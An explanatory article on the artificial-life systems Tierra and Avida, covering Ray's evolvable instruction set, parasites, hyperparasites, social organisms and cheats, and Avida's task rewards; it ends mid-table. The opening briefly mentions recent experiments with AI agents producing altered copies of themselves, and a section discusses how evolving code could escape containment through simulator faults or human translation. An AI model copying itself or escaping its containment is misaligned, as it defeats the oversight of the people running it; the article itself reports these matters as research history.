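# Digital organisms in Tierra and Avida, and what they show about software that copies itself

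## What is a digital organism, and how does one copy itself?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself inside a virtual computer and can pass copying errors on to its copies. Researchers in artificial life, a field that took shape in the late 1980s, keep populations of these programs to watch evolution happen in something other than DNA. The two best-known systems are Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990, and Avida, which followed in 1993. In both, short programs compete for processor time and memory, and the ones that copy themselves well crowd out the rest. Both systems produced programs that nobody had written. Some were parasites that reproduced by running other programs' code, some evolved ways around rules that the experimenters had set to steer them, and some evolved complex functions. Complexity did not keep growing in either system.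 In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to many of the same questions with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can act on a computer and, in some experiments, produce altered copies of themselves.

Ray came to the subject from tropical botany. Around 1980, when he was a graduate student at Harvard, a Go player from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab mentioned to him that a computer program can copy itself. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls thinking that if such a program made errors in its copies, evolution should follow. It took him about ten years to learn enough about computers to try.

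### Copying, variation and unequal reproduction

Evolution by natural selection requires that something make copies of itself or get copies made, that some copies differ from the original and pass the difference on to their own copies, and that these differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Ray summarizes Darwin's conditions as self-replication in a finite environment with heritable variation. His finite environment takes the place of the third condition, because programs cannot all keep multiplying once they have filled a limited memory. But limited memory guarantees only that some programs lose out. If the losers were picked at random, the population would drift without adapting.

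A digital organism's genome is the sequence of instructions that its copies inherit. An organism's fitness is how many copies it makes that can themselves reproduce, compared with its rivals, so a program that produced thousands of sterile fragments would have no fitness. In Tierra the genome is also the body, because the organism copies the same string of instructions that it runs to do the copying. Ray therefore compared his organisms to the RNA molecules that may have both carried hereditary information and done the chemical work before DNA-based life.

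Plenty of software meets the three conditions without counting as a digital organism. One example is a genetic algorithm, the optimisation method that John Holland set out in 1975. The programmer encodes candidate solutions to a problem, such as the shape of a wing, as strings of symbols. A master program scores every string, copies the high scorers, alters a few symbols at random and starts the next round. The population evolves, often very effectively, but the strings themselves do nothing. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, objected that such strings contain no mechanism for replication, because the simulator copies whatever survives its own selection step. A mutation can therefore improve or worsen the wing that a string describes, but it can't change how well the string copies itself or make it rely on a neighbour's ability to copy.

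A computer virus carries the code for its own copying but lacks useful variation. A copying error nearly always produces a program that fails to run, which leaves selection almost nothing to act on. Ray put viruses, worms and the programs of Core War (a game in which rival programs fight over one memory) in the same class, as capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution". This was a judgement about the machine code of the day, based on the argument about brittleness below, and he offered no measurement for it.

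Genetic algorithms and Tierra also differ in where selection comes from. Selection is imposed when an experimenter's rule or score determines which programs reproduce or earn a reward. It is unimposed when it depends only on which programs manage to copy themselves under limited resources. Ray called these artificial and natural selection. In 1991 he wrote, without testing the claim, that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms left to themselves would find ways of exploiting one another that no experimenter would think to reward. Avida, which added rewards for tasks, later provided some evidence about this claim.

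### Why ordinary machine code breaks, and what Ray changed

A processor executes machine code, a list of numbers in which each instruction specifies an operation and, usually, its operands, the things to operate on. A jump instruction might make the processor continue from memory address 5,061. If one bit of that number flips, the processor continues from an arbitrary address instead. If an instruction is inserted near the start of the program, everything after it moves down by one place, and every jump to a fixed address in that later part lands on the wrong instruction. Ray called such code brittle, meaning that the ratio of working programs to possible programs is virtually zero.

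In October 1989 Ray presented his plan to the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute, and most of them thought brittleness would make it fail. By Ray's account, Chris Langton, Doyne Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest all told him that randomly mutating a standard computer language would produce only junk. Only Steen Rasmussen, who was already running similar experiments, had full faith in the approach. Ray answered that the same objection applies to the genetic code. Random changes to DNA are almost always harmful or neutral, yet evolution has managed with the rare beneficial ones. Ray's accounts of his own confidence differ. In the 1993 essay he did not entirely accept the sceptics' concerns, but Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, quotes him as saying that he believed them and went ahead partly to find out why the approach would not work.

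Ray redesigned the language, and one change was to make it very small. He pointed out that most instruction sets are larger than they look, because people count the operations and forget the operands. Some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have ten operations, but each comes with one or two operands that can take a huge range of values. Ray counted about a hundred billion distinct instructions, so a mutation in such a language has about that many possible results. The language he wrote for Tierra has 32 instructions, operands included, which is the same order of magnitude as the 64 codons and 20 amino acids of the genetic code. Those 32 instructions use every possible five-bit pattern, so flipping any bit turns one legal instruction into another.

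He reduced the number of instructions by banning numeric operands. Tierran instructions act only on the processor's registers (slots that each hold a single number) and its stack, a small temporary store for numbers. A program that needs a particular number has to build it. To get 4, for instance, it sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit to make 1, and shifts the bits left twice, doubling the value to 2 and then 4.

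The other change concerned jumps. Tierran has no numeric operands, so a jump can't specify its target by a numeric address. Ray borrowed an alternative from molecular biology, where diffusion brings a protein into contact with a molecule whose surface fits its own. Two Tierran instructions, nop0 and nop1, do nothing when executed and serve only to form patterns, which Ray called templates. If a jump is followed by the template 0 0 0 1, the system searches outward from the jump in both directions for the nearest occurrence of the complement, 1 1 1 0, and execution resumes just after it. If there is no match within the search limit, which Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions, the jump has no effect and the organism incurs an error. This method, called template addressing, allows jumps to reach their targets even after code moves in memory or gains an instruction in the middle.

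Template addressing does not protect the templates themselves from mutation. The first organism that Ray wrote is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are nops, so 60% of all possible one-bit mutations hit a template. Ray calculated that four in five of these turn the nop into another instruction, which breaks or resizes the template, while the fifth leaves a valid template that points elsewhere. A mutated template can still match a pattern in the organism's own code. It can also match one in a neighbour's code, because the search ignores the boundaries between organisms, and this is what made the parasites possible.

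In the 1993 essay, Ray added the requirement that the processor handle meaningless conditions without halting or crashing, and he put it ahead of the others. Random changes will eventually produce every such condition the machine allows, and a single halt or crash would end the experiment. In these conditions, Tierra's processor does nothing except perhaps set an error flag, then moves on to the next instruction.

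Nobody knew how much each of these changes contributed. Ray did not run ordinary machine code alongside Tierran as a control, and he did not try the small instruction set without the templates. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer version of the 1991 paper, says that because his first design worked at the first attempt, "it is not known what features are essential for evolvability". Tierra did show that a language quite close to normal machine code can evolve, which was more than most of the Los Alamos group had expected. *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998) calls the original virtual computer "very poorly designed", except in the features that make it evolvable.

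### Memory, time and death in Tierra

Tierra (Spanish for Earth) is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine nobody has built. Its organisms live in one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. In most of the early work, the soup held 60,000 instructions, or 300,000 bits. Each organism occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor, with four registers, a ten-word stack, an error flag and an instruction pointer that marks the next instruction to execute.

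Each organism in Tierra has exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to at most one other, which it can request for a daughter. It can read and run any other organism's code but cannot overwrite it. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable membrane. He wanted a barrier because structures in Core War, and in other artificial worlds without one, tended to destroy each other on contact. Nearly all of Tierra's ecology depended on organisms' access to each other's code.

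The scheduler, or slicer, keeps the living organisms in a ring and gives each in turn a short burst of processor time, called a slice. A newborn joins the ring just ahead of its mother, so it waits a full round for its first turn. The slice can depend on genome length. For a genome of L instructions, it is proportional to L^p, where the experimenter chooses the exponent p. Reproduction requires copying all L instructions and takes a number of steps roughly proportional to L, so the number of reproductions per slice is roughly proportional to L^(p−1). Genome length makes no difference when p = 1, and longer genomes have the advantage when p is greater than 1. When p = 0, every organism gets the same slice, so one half as long as its neighbour, with an equally efficient copying routine, reproduces about twice as often.

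A routine called the reaper starts killing organisms when the soup is about 80% full. Ray explained to the Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that without it the organisms would live forever and leave no room for births. The reaper keeps the organisms in a queue. Newborns enter at the bottom, and the reaper kills the organism at the top whenever it has to free space. An organism that executes an instruction wrongly moves up one place, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors. Correctly executing either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error moves an organism down one place, unless it has made more errors than the one below. Badly broken programs therefore die younger than sound ones, and every organism's chance of death rises with age. The reaper kills an organism by taking away its memory and processor, but the code stays in place until something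 else overwrites it.

The experimenter imposes little of the selection in Tierra. Ray did write the reaper's rule, which penalises errors, but neither the reaper nor the slicer depends on how a program reproduces. They treat a program that copies itself by a method Ray never imagined the same as the one he wrote. The slicer's exponent is a harder case, because a constant slice favours short genomes. If genomes then shrink, that is partly the experimenter's doing. In Levy's account, Ray says that selection at the outset favours efficiency because of "the size bias we set up", and that the interesting part begins when organisms start to exploit each other, which no setting requires.

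Variation has several sources. The system flips bits at random throughout the soup, and Ray generally set this background rate at one bit for every 10,000 instructions executed by the whole population. He compared these flips to mutations from cosmic rays. Because of them, no organism can live forever, even if the reaper never removes it. Copying also introduces errors, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. With an 80-instruction genome, between one daughter in 12 and one in 31 has a copying error. The background flips add a comparable amount. A full soup holds about 375 organisms of that size, which together execute about 300,000 instructions in one round of reproduction. In that time, about 30 bits flip in the soup and roughly one organism in 25 is altered. These are ordinary working rates, but Ray also ran experiments in which he raised the mutation rate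 until populations collapsed.

The instructions also misfire occasionally. The instruction that adds one sometimes adds two or nothing, and the one that shifts bits to the left may shift them twice. These flaws don't change the parent's genome, but they can cause errors in what it does, including what it writes into its daughter. Ray also found a source of new genomes that he had not planned. Evolution continued even when he switched mutation off, because some parasites copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code from one organism to another.

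In Tierra, an organism must measure its own length before it can reproduce. A bit flip replaces one instruction with another, so it cannot by itself make a genome longer or shorter. Genome length changes when a mutation disrupts the measuring routine and the organism sets aside too much or too little memory for its daughter.

### One reproduction, step by step

Ray wrote one organism by hand, the ancestor. He already had a program that copied itself on a real computer, and he translated it into Tierran to debug the simulator. In *The Tierran Ancestor*, Ray (1995) stresses that he gave the ancestor no function beyond copying itself and no particular potential to evolve. Its genome has 80 instructions, numbered 0 to 79. Of these, 48 are nops that form its templates, and three of the other 32 are spacers that stop neighbouring templates from running together. Ray printed the full annotated listing,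 so readers can follow the program from start to finish.

The ancestor first finds its own beginning, which is marked by a template of four nops, 1 1 1 1, in positions 0 to 3. It builds the number 4, the length of a template, and then executes an instruction that searches backwards for the complement of 0 0 0 0. The search returns 4, the address just past the match, and the program subtracts the template's length to get 0, its starting address. To find its end, it executes another instruction, which searches forwards for the template 1 1 1 0 in positions 75 to 78 and returns 79. The program adds 1 to include a spacer at the end, then subtracts the starting address to get its length, 80. Its registers now hold both the starting address and the length.

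Once the ancestor has its length, it requests a block of 80 memory locations from the operating system. The system allocates the block, gives the ancestor write access to it and puts its address in a register. The ancestor then calls its copy procedure, again by template. The call carries the pattern 0 0 1 1, and the procedure begins with 1 1 0 0. The procedure saves the registers on the stack and enters a loop. On each pass, it copies one instruction from mother to daughter, subtracts one from the count of instructions left to copy, checks whether the count has reached zero, moves both addresses forward by one, and jumps back to the start of the loop.

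When the count reaches zero, the procedure restores the registers and returns, and the ancestor executes the `divide` instruction. The ancestor can then no longer write to the daughter's memory. The daughter receives its own instruction pointer and a place in both the slicer's ring and the reaper's queue. It is now an independent program, and it starts by measuring itself, as the ancestor did. The ancestor jumps back to the request for memory without measuring itself again, and it keeps producing daughters until it dies.

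Ray reports that the first reproduction takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Counting them through the listing gives the same totals.

| Stage | Positions in the genome | Steps, first time | Steps, later times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find both ends and compute the length | 0–26 | 27 | 0 |
| Jump back to the request for memory | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| Request memory and call the copy procedure | 27–28 | 2 | 2 |
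| Save the registers and enter the loop | 44–50 | 7 | 7 |
| Copy 80 instructions | 51–61 | 794 | 794 |
| Restore the registers and return | 71–74 | 4 | 4 |
| Pass over the call's template and divide | 29–33 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 839 | 813 |

The loop accounts for about 95% of the work. It takes ten steps to copy one instruction. Four of these are nops that form the address of the exit jump, and the processor has to step through them whenever it doesn't take the exit. On the last pass it takes the jump after four steps, so the total is 79 × 10 + 4 = 794 steps. This left plenty of room for improvement. An organism with fewer instructions to copy, or a loop that used fewer steps for each, would reproduce faster, and selection could favour either change without any direction from Ray. He said that the organisms that evolved made his own look not particularly clever.

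A run began with one ancestor in an otherwise empty soup. It and its descendants executed about 400,000 instructions before they filled the memory to the reaper's threshold. This took about two minutes on Ray's development machine, a Toshiba laptop that ran 12 million Tierran instructions an hour. From then on every birth required a death, and at first most organisms reproduced only once before the reaper killed them.

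### Why Ray kept evolving code inside a virtual computer

According to Levy, Ray first planned to release his programs in the memory of a real, isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. A year earlier, in November 1988, a Cornell student had released a worm that spread across the internet, though it could not evolve. Levy writes that a program that could evolve might become as hard to get rid of as DDT-resistant insects, and one careless or malicious person with a disk could have let it out. In Levy's account, Langton and Farmer proposed that Ray invent an imaginary computer and simulate it instead. In his 1993 essay, Ray does not mention their advice and presents the virtual computer as his answer to brittleness.

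Ray pointed out in 1991 that a Tierran organism is a program only to the Tierra simulator. Real processors run different machine languages, in which the organism's instructions mean nothing, so an organism copied onto another computer is just data, no more of a threat than a word processor's text file. Ray called the danger of evolving viruses the most urgent reason for using a virtual machine, and he gave two others. Organisms written for a real processor would become obsolete along with it, while a virtual computer can move to new hardware. Real machine code might also be too brittle to evolve, which, he noted, could make the other two reasons moot. If ordinary code cannot evolve, there is little to contain, but containment matters a good deal if somebody finds a way to make code evolvable. It helps that Ray's way of doing so existed only inside the simulator.

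Tierra's original instruction set also had no mechanism for input or output (Ray 1995, *Instruction Set #1*), so an organism could not send anything out of the soup or read anything from outside it. Since real computers can't run the organisms' code directly either, the two obvious ways for one to escape are through a fault in the simulator or with the help of a person who translates it into real code.

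Ray was interested in both outside contact and translation. He listed the lack of input and output among the deficiencies of the first instruction set, and later sets added them. He also hoped to evolve useful software. In the longer version of the 1991 paper, he proposes to put application code into the genomes of digital organisms, let it evolve towards greater efficiency, and translate the result back into the machine language of real computers. The translated code would be a working program, so the comparison with a text file would no longer apply.

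By 1995 Ray was planning a version of Tierra that would run across a network of computers. In his proposal (Ray 1995), he promised hard limits on each organism's communication to stop mutants from flooding the network, and suggested that organisms charged for network access would evolve to use less of it. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, the security expert who had helped track down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

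## How did parasites and hyperparasites arise in Tierra?

Tierra's organisms could read and run each other's code but could not write over it. Within the first few million instructions of a typical run, programs appeared that had lost their own copying routine and reproduced by running another organism's. Ray called them parasites. He later found programs that resisted the parasites, hyperparasites that took over the parasites' processors, programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that broke into the groups. This sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers he used for long runs.

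### One flipped bit

In the ancestor, the template 1 1 0 0 marks the start of the copying procedure and 1 1 1 0 marks the end of the genome, so the two differ in a single place. A mutation that flips the low-order bit of instruction 42 changes a nop0 to a nop1, which turns the marker for the copying procedure into a second end marker.

When an organism born with this mutation measures itself, its forward search for the end stops at the altered marker, now the nearest match, and returns 44 instead of 79. Adding 1 for the spacer gives a length of 45. The organism requests 45 memory locations and copies instructions 0 to 44 into them. Its daughter has the code for measuring itself, requesting memory, calling the copying procedure and dividing, but lacks the copying procedure itself. Ray named genotypes by their length and a three-letter serial code, so the ancestor is 80aaa and this daughter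 is 45aaa. When 45aaa measures itself, it finds the same altered marker and gets 45 again, so its daughters can have the same length.

45aaa can't reproduce on its own. It searches for the template 1 1 0 0, which no longer occurs anywhere in its genome. But the search continues past its own boundary, covering the length of two and a half to five ancestors on either side. If it finds the template in an ancestor, the processor of 45aaa jumps into that ancestor's copying procedure and keeps its own registers and stack. The procedure copies whatever the registers point to, and they hold the address and length of 45aaa and the address of the memory allocated for its daughter. When no instructions are left to copy, the procedure returns to the address stored on the stack, which lies in 45aaa, and 45aaa divides.

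The ancestor's listing implies that the 80-instruction mutant also needs a neighbour. The same flipped bit that shortens the genome changes the mutant's marker to 1 1 1 0, so its call for 1 1 0 0 finds no match in its own code. It can produce the first 45aaa only by running another organism's procedure.

This route requires one particular bit out of 400 to flip. At Ray's usual rates, a copying error would flip that bit once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in roughly 4 to 10 million executed instructions. The background flips would hit it in some organism about once in 8 million instructions. Together they would produce the mutation every three to five million instructions, which agrees with when Ray saw parasites emerge. He gives the flip only as an example of how a parasite can arise, and there may be other routes. But a table in Ray's longer paper lists 191 automatically recorded genotypes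 of length 45, against 7 each of lengths 44 and 46, which suggests that evolution favoured length 45. Many of the 191 may be variants of one another, so they don't count as 191 separate origins.

The parasites' shorter genome helps them reproduce faster because there is less to copy. In *parasites*, Ray (1996) says they are almost twice as fast as their hosts. A count through the ancestor's listing gives 463 steps for each of a parasite's later reproductions and 813 for the ancestor's, so a parasite that always finds a host reproduces about 1.76 times as fast. This assumes that every organism gets the same slice of processor time. The advantage disappears if slices are proportional to genome length. Ray studied the ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small organisms, and those soups were full of parasites.

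The parasite also needs hosts that use the marker it searches for. The ancestor's descendants inherit that marker unless a mutation changes it, so the parasite can use almost any working copying procedure within reach. Burgos and Polani (2015), in *Informational parasites in code evolution*, found a similar condition in a quite different model, where agents learn about a shared environment from each other's messages. If every agent can interpret the code, nobody has to know who sent a message, but this also makes informational parasites possible. The agents pass on information about their surroundings and don't copy one another, so the model supports the general point about shared codes more than any claim specific to Tierra.

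### Resistant hosts, and a parasite that got past them

Some organisms of length 79 resisted parasites. Ray placed one parasite, 45aaa, in a soup between two organisms of genotype 79aab. The parasite reproduced a little and soon died out. When he used the ancestor instead of 79aab, the ancestor and the parasite both persisted indefinitely, with their numbers rising and falling in a stable cycle. In soups that he left to evolve, organisms of length 79 sometimes dominated for long periods, during which new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

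Ray's 1991 papers don't explain how 79aab resisted. Ray (1993), in *Synthetic Life*, describes one defence that he had worked out, but doesn't tie it to a genotype. It works because 45aaa, like the ancestor, measures itself only once and then relies on its registers to keep its address and length. The ancestor's copying procedure saves those numbers on the stack and restores them before returning, but an immune host's code fails to preserve them. A parasite that has run this code can no longer locate or measure its own genome, so it can't go on copying itself. That would fit the test with 79aab, in which the parasite reproduced somewhat before it disappeared.

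The immune host loses its own measurements in the same way, but it measures itself again before each reproduction. Ray notes that this takes extra steps. In the ancestor, it would add 26 steps to the usual 813, or about 3%.

An organism could also defend itself by changing the marker, but this would take two mutations more or less together. If the ancestor's instructions 30 and 41 both flipped from one nop to the other, the copying procedure would begin with 1 0 0 0 and the organism's own call would match it, while a parasite's call for 1 1 0 0 would not. Either flip alone leaves the organism unable to call its own procedure. This kind of defence can still evolve. *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, a later University of Oklahoma dissertation, reports an experiment that added a hand-designed predator to Tierra and let both sides mutate.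 The prey evolved templates that the predators could not find, and the predators then evolved templates that found them again.

Parasites of length 51 occasionally invaded soups that length-79 organisms had dominated. Ray tested 15 of these genotypes against 79aab. The first 14, from 51aaa to 51aan, failed to invade, but 51aao entered a stable cycle with the host. 51aao descended directly from 45aaa and had seven instructions in place of instruction 39. Ray did not know where the seven came from, and he concluded only that 51aao had evolved some way around the immunity. He wrote in a 1993 essay that parasites can defeat hosts with the forgetful code by measuring themselves before every reproduction, as the hosts do. Instruction 39 comes right after the template that sends a parasite back for its next reproduction, so an insertion there could plausibly have redirected the parasite to the measuring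 code. This is a conjecture from the listing, and the seven instructions may have worked some other way.

Ray (1996), in *immunity*, illustrates the contest between hosts and parasites with four pictures of the same soup. In the first, hosts are common and parasites are rare. In the second, parasites have multiplied until hosts are scarce, and a few immune hosts have appeared. In the third, the immune hosts have spread, leaving the parasites confined to one end of memory. In the last, immune hosts dominate while the parasites and susceptible hosts decline. Ray adds that parasites generally return after a while.

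### How hyperparasites captured the parasites' processors

Genotype 80gai is as long as the ancestor and differs from it by 19 instructions. Ray traced its effect on parasites to two changes. The ancestor's copying procedure ends by returning to whatever code called it, but 80gai's ends by jumping into 80gai's own reproduction loop, so a parasite's processor that enters the procedure doesn't return to the parasite's code. 80gai also measures itself after every reproduction, which writes its address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running the code. Its own processor already holds these numbers, but in a parasite's processor they replace the parasite's address and length.

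The parasite still gets one daughter, because its registers hold its own numbers during the first copy. After that, its processor copies 80gai. In *hyper-parasites*, Ray (1996) shows a hyperparasite producing two daughters at once, one with its own processor and one with a captured one. Hyperparasites can reproduce alone, but they reproduce faster while there are parasites to exploit. By Ray's account, they drove the parasites to extinction.

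*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs, calls the parasites' method informational parasitism and the hyperparasites' method energy parasitism. The distinction matters because any number of parasites can run the same copying procedure without using it up, whereas processor time spent copying 80gai is no longer available for copying the parasite.

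Besides readable code, hyperparasites need registers that other programs' code can change. Tierra's write protection covers memory but not the registers, so whatever code a processor runs can change them, and the system keeps no separate record that would send the processor back to the genome it started with. A parasite therefore exposes its registers every time it runs a neighbour's code. Immune hosts also rely on repeated self-measurement, which is half of 80gai's method, so a host with that defence may already have had most of what it needed to become a hyperparasite. Ray does not say whether 80gai descended from such a host.

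### Programs that reproduced only in groups, and their cheats

Once the parasites had gone, hyperparasites dominated the soup and most organisms had closely related neighbours. Under these conditions Ray found a class of what he called social organisms, which were 61 instructions long and could reproduce only beside others like themselves.

One of them, 61acg, depends on its neighbours because of a single jump. After reproducing, it has to return to its measuring code at the beginning of its genome, but the jump that should take it there searches for a template at the end of the genome. If another organism of the same kind occupies the memory just before it, the search finds the template in that neighbour's tail. The processor then runs off the end of the neighbour, executing nothing important, and enters 61acg from the top. If the organism just before it has no matching tail, 61acg fails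 to reproduce.

Ray thought this arrangement spread because it allowed smaller genomes. These organisms have 61 instructions, 24% fewer than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three nops instead of four. Three nops allow only eight patterns, so one template may have to serve two purposes. Catching each other's jumps helped the organisms cope with the shortage of patterns.

Ray also connected the groups to kinship. Related organisms share genes, and biologists expect relatedness to favour cooperation, so he thought a uniform soup was the right place for social behaviour to evolve. He observed 61acg appear in a uniform soup, but he reports no test in which he varied relatedness. The mechanism requires a neighbour with the right template in its tail, and an unrelated organism with that template would serve as well. The organisms cooperate in the sense that they depend on each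 other, but from the listing, the neighbour doesn't seem to give anything up, since the processor that passes through its tail belongs to 61acg and uses 61acg's time.

The jumps between neighbours allowed cheats such as 27aab, which is only 27 instructions long. When 27aab lies between two social organisms, it catches the processor on its way from one to the other. It loads its own address and length into the registers and passes control to the social organism below, at a point just after the measuring code. The social organism therefore never corrects these values, and its processor copies 27aab. Ray called these cheats hyper-hyper-parasites. Like hyperparasites, they need unprotected registers, but they must also lie where a processor passes between neighbours.

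Encounters like this, between a cheat and the organisms on both sides of it, may be uncommon in Tierra. *Tierra's missing neutrality*, a later study of how genotypes in Tierra affect one another, found that most organisms interact in pairs and that interactions among three or more are very rare. Ray doesn't say how many runs produced groups and cheats. In his 1993 essay, he writes that immunity evolved in "some runs" and hyperparasites "sometimes", so a run may not reach every stage.

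### Population tests with mutation switched off

Ray set the mutation rate to zero to study how existing genotypes affected each other's numbers. When parasites were present, he also had to require that organisms breed true, because parasites scrambled genomes even without mutation.

When 45aaa and the ancestor shared a soup, their populations rose and fell in turn. The parasites reproduced faster and became common, which left fewer hosts. Most parasites were then too far from any copying procedure to find one, so their calls failed. These errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts recovered, and the parasites could multiply again.

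Ray called these Lotka-Volterra cycles, after the model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s for predators and prey. With H for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, the model is

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

Here a is the prey's growth rate without predators, b is the rate at which encounters kill prey, c is the rate at which encounters produce new predators, and d is the predators' death rate. The populations oscillate, and the predators peak slightly after the prey. NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics*, a teaching page, lists among the model's assumptions that the prey grow exponentially without predators and that the predators starve without prey.

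The assumption that predators starve without prey fits Tierra well, because 45aaa can't reproduce without a host. The equation for the prey fits badly, because hosts in a full soup can't grow exponentially and a parasite that runs a host's code doesn't kill it. The cycles therefore show that the parasites depend on the hosts and that each population limits the other, but not that the interaction itself harms the host. The Oklahoma dissertation also reports robust "Lotka-Volterra-like" cycles with a predator that had to take processor time from its prey to survive. Cycles evidently arise in Tierra whether a predator takes processor time from its prey or a parasite only runs its host's code.

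Ray also tested organisms that could copy themselves unaided, to see which lengths could coexist. He put one organism of length 79 in a soup with one of another length and tracked the population of each.

| Length of the competitor | Outcome against length 79 |
|---|---|
| 80 and 81 | Stable cycle; both survived |
| 82 | Stable for about 4 million instructions, then chaotic, with neither ahead |
| 89 | Extinct in under 1 million instructions; it needed about 40% more steps than normal to reproduce |
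| 90 | Chaotic, with length 79 ahead |
| 93 | Extinct after about 6 million instructions |

Organisms slightly longer than 82 instructions behaved like those of length 82. Lengths 79 and 80 were evenly matched, which suggests that the resistant hosts' dominance did not come from being one instruction shorter. This evidence is indirect, because the test may have used a different genotype of length 79.

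He then built a community of hosts in 20 lengths and ran it for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he reran the same community with the parasite 45aaa added, for the same number of instructions, 15 host lengths survived along with the parasite. Ray suggested that this was a keystone effect, known from food webs, in which one species keeps others from crowding each other out.

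Ray describes one run with the parasite and one without. Runs of a chaotic system can differ widely by chance, and we can't tell how widely from a single pair. The parasite may also have only delayed the loss of host lengths. Both runs lasted 30 million instructions, but parasites executed some of those instructions in the run with the parasite, so the hosts had fewer generations in which to displace each other. If that run had been longer, it might still have ended with eight host lengths.

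The Oklahoma dissertation offers some independent support for the general idea. With mutation off, its predators kept several competing prey types alive if they ate disproportionately many of the most common type, but not if they ate each type in proportion to its numbers. With mutation on, communities under persistent, intensive predation were consistently more diverse than communities without it. It's less clear that this explains Ray's result, because his parasite had no preference for common hosts. It used the nearest copying procedure it could find, and the hosts it used lost nothing directly.

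### Was "parasite" the right word?

Ray wrote in 1991 that the parasites cause their hosts "no direct harm, except as competitors". In his 1993 essay he called the relationship commensal, meaning that one party benefits and the other is unaffected. The host keeps its processor time, the parasite cannot overwrite its memory, and its code works just as well after a parasite has run it. The host does lose space in the soup, as it would to any fast-breeding neighbour. But the parasite 45aaa can compete for that space only because the hosts supply its copying code. Hosts that denied parasites the use of that code were able to dominate the soup, which suggests that the competition harmed hosts enough to give resistant ones an advantage.

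In biology, parasitism usually means that the host is worse off. Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, a thesis partly on coevolution in Avida, says that the hosts of obligate parasites (those that cannot live without a host) "often pay severely". By that standard, the hyperparasite best deserves the name among the organisms in Tierra. It takes its victim's processor time, and the victim may leave no more than one daughter of its own. 45aaa is a parasite in the narrower sense that it can't copy itself without running another program's copying code.

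Ray's evidence consists of program listings, the results of putting genotypes together, and counts of which ones survived. The listings establish quite firmly what 45aaa and 80gai do, because anyone can follow the jumps in the code. "Immunity", "sociality" and "cheating" are names Ray chose as a trained ecologist. He wrote that "it seems that what we see is what we know", and warned that other biologists would probably recognise whatever their own speciality had taught them to look for.

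In one experiment, Ray split the ancestor's code between two organisms. One, 46 instructions long, could measure itself, request memory and divide, but had no copying procedure. The other, 64 instructions long, had the copying procedure but not the code for requesting memory and dividing. Neither could reproduce alone. When they were in the same soup, each used the other's code for the steps it lacked, and both persisted. Ray called this mutualism. Like parasitism, it depended on organisms being able to run a neighbour's code. Ray did not know whether such a pair had ever evolved without his help.

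## What did Avida add, and what did rewards for tasks produce?

Tierra's first organisms did nothing except reproduce, and Ray tested some of his ideas on a single pair of runs. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami, who had just arrived at Caltech, tried to get Tierra's organisms to do arithmetic. According to Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, he supplied them with numbers, monitored their output, and gave extra processor time to any that output the sum of two inputs. The organisms evolved to do some simple tasks this way, but Adami found Tierra limiting as an experimental tool. In the summer of 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began writing a replacement, Avida. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 magazine feature, Adami credits Tierra with proving that programs can evolve, and says he wanted something he could experiment on, as Richard Lenski did with the bacterium *E. coli*.

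### A separate memory and eight neighbours

Each Avida organism has its own memory, which holds its genome. To reproduce, it extends this memory, copies its genome into the new space one instruction at a time, and divides. Avida kept Ray's template addressing, with three kinds of nop instead of two, but an organism searches only its own memory for a match. By default, it can't read or write another organism's code. A mutation like the one that produced the parasite 45aaa would leave an Avida organism sterile, because its search can't reach a neighbour's copying procedure.

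The organisms live on a grid, one to a cell, and in the usual arrangement each cell has eight neighbours. A newborn goes into a cell next to its parent, or into the parent's own cell, and kills any organism already there. Organisms normally die only this way, so Avida needs no reaper.

Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, chose the grid because they thought a successful genotype could take over too quickly in Tierra, and the population might then get stuck with it. Tierra's reaper keeps one queue for the whole soup, so a birth at one end can kill an organism at the other. On a grid of 60 by 60 cells whose opposite edges join, a successful genotype needs at least 30 successive births to reach the far side, and other genotypes keep evolving in the meantime.

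Adami and Brown supported this with the ages that genotypes reached. In Tierra, the number of genotypes fell with age τ roughly as τ^−1.6, or faster, up to a cut-off. In Avida it fell as τ^−1.14. Doubling the age therefore cut the number of genotypes to about a third or less in Tierra and to a little under half in Avida. They took Avida's larger share of old genotypes as a sign of greater diversity. This inference is plausible but indirect, and the two systems differ in more than their geometry.

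### How merit and copying costs set the rate of reproduction

Avida gives each organism a number called merit, which sets the speed of its processor. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. Organisms raise their merit by reading numbers that Avida supplies, computing certain functions of them and writing out the results.

In the best-known version of the system, each organism receives processor time in proportion to its genome length multiplied by its rewards. Fitness is the rate at which it receives this time, divided by the number of steps it needs to produce one offspring:

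fitness = (genome length × product of rewards) / steps per offspring

The standard ancestor in that version has 50 instructions, earns no rewards (so the product is 1) and takes 189 steps to reproduce. The other rows in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Organism, 50 instructions long | Product of rewards | Steps per offspring | Fitness relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
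| Ancestor | 1 | 189 | 1.00 |
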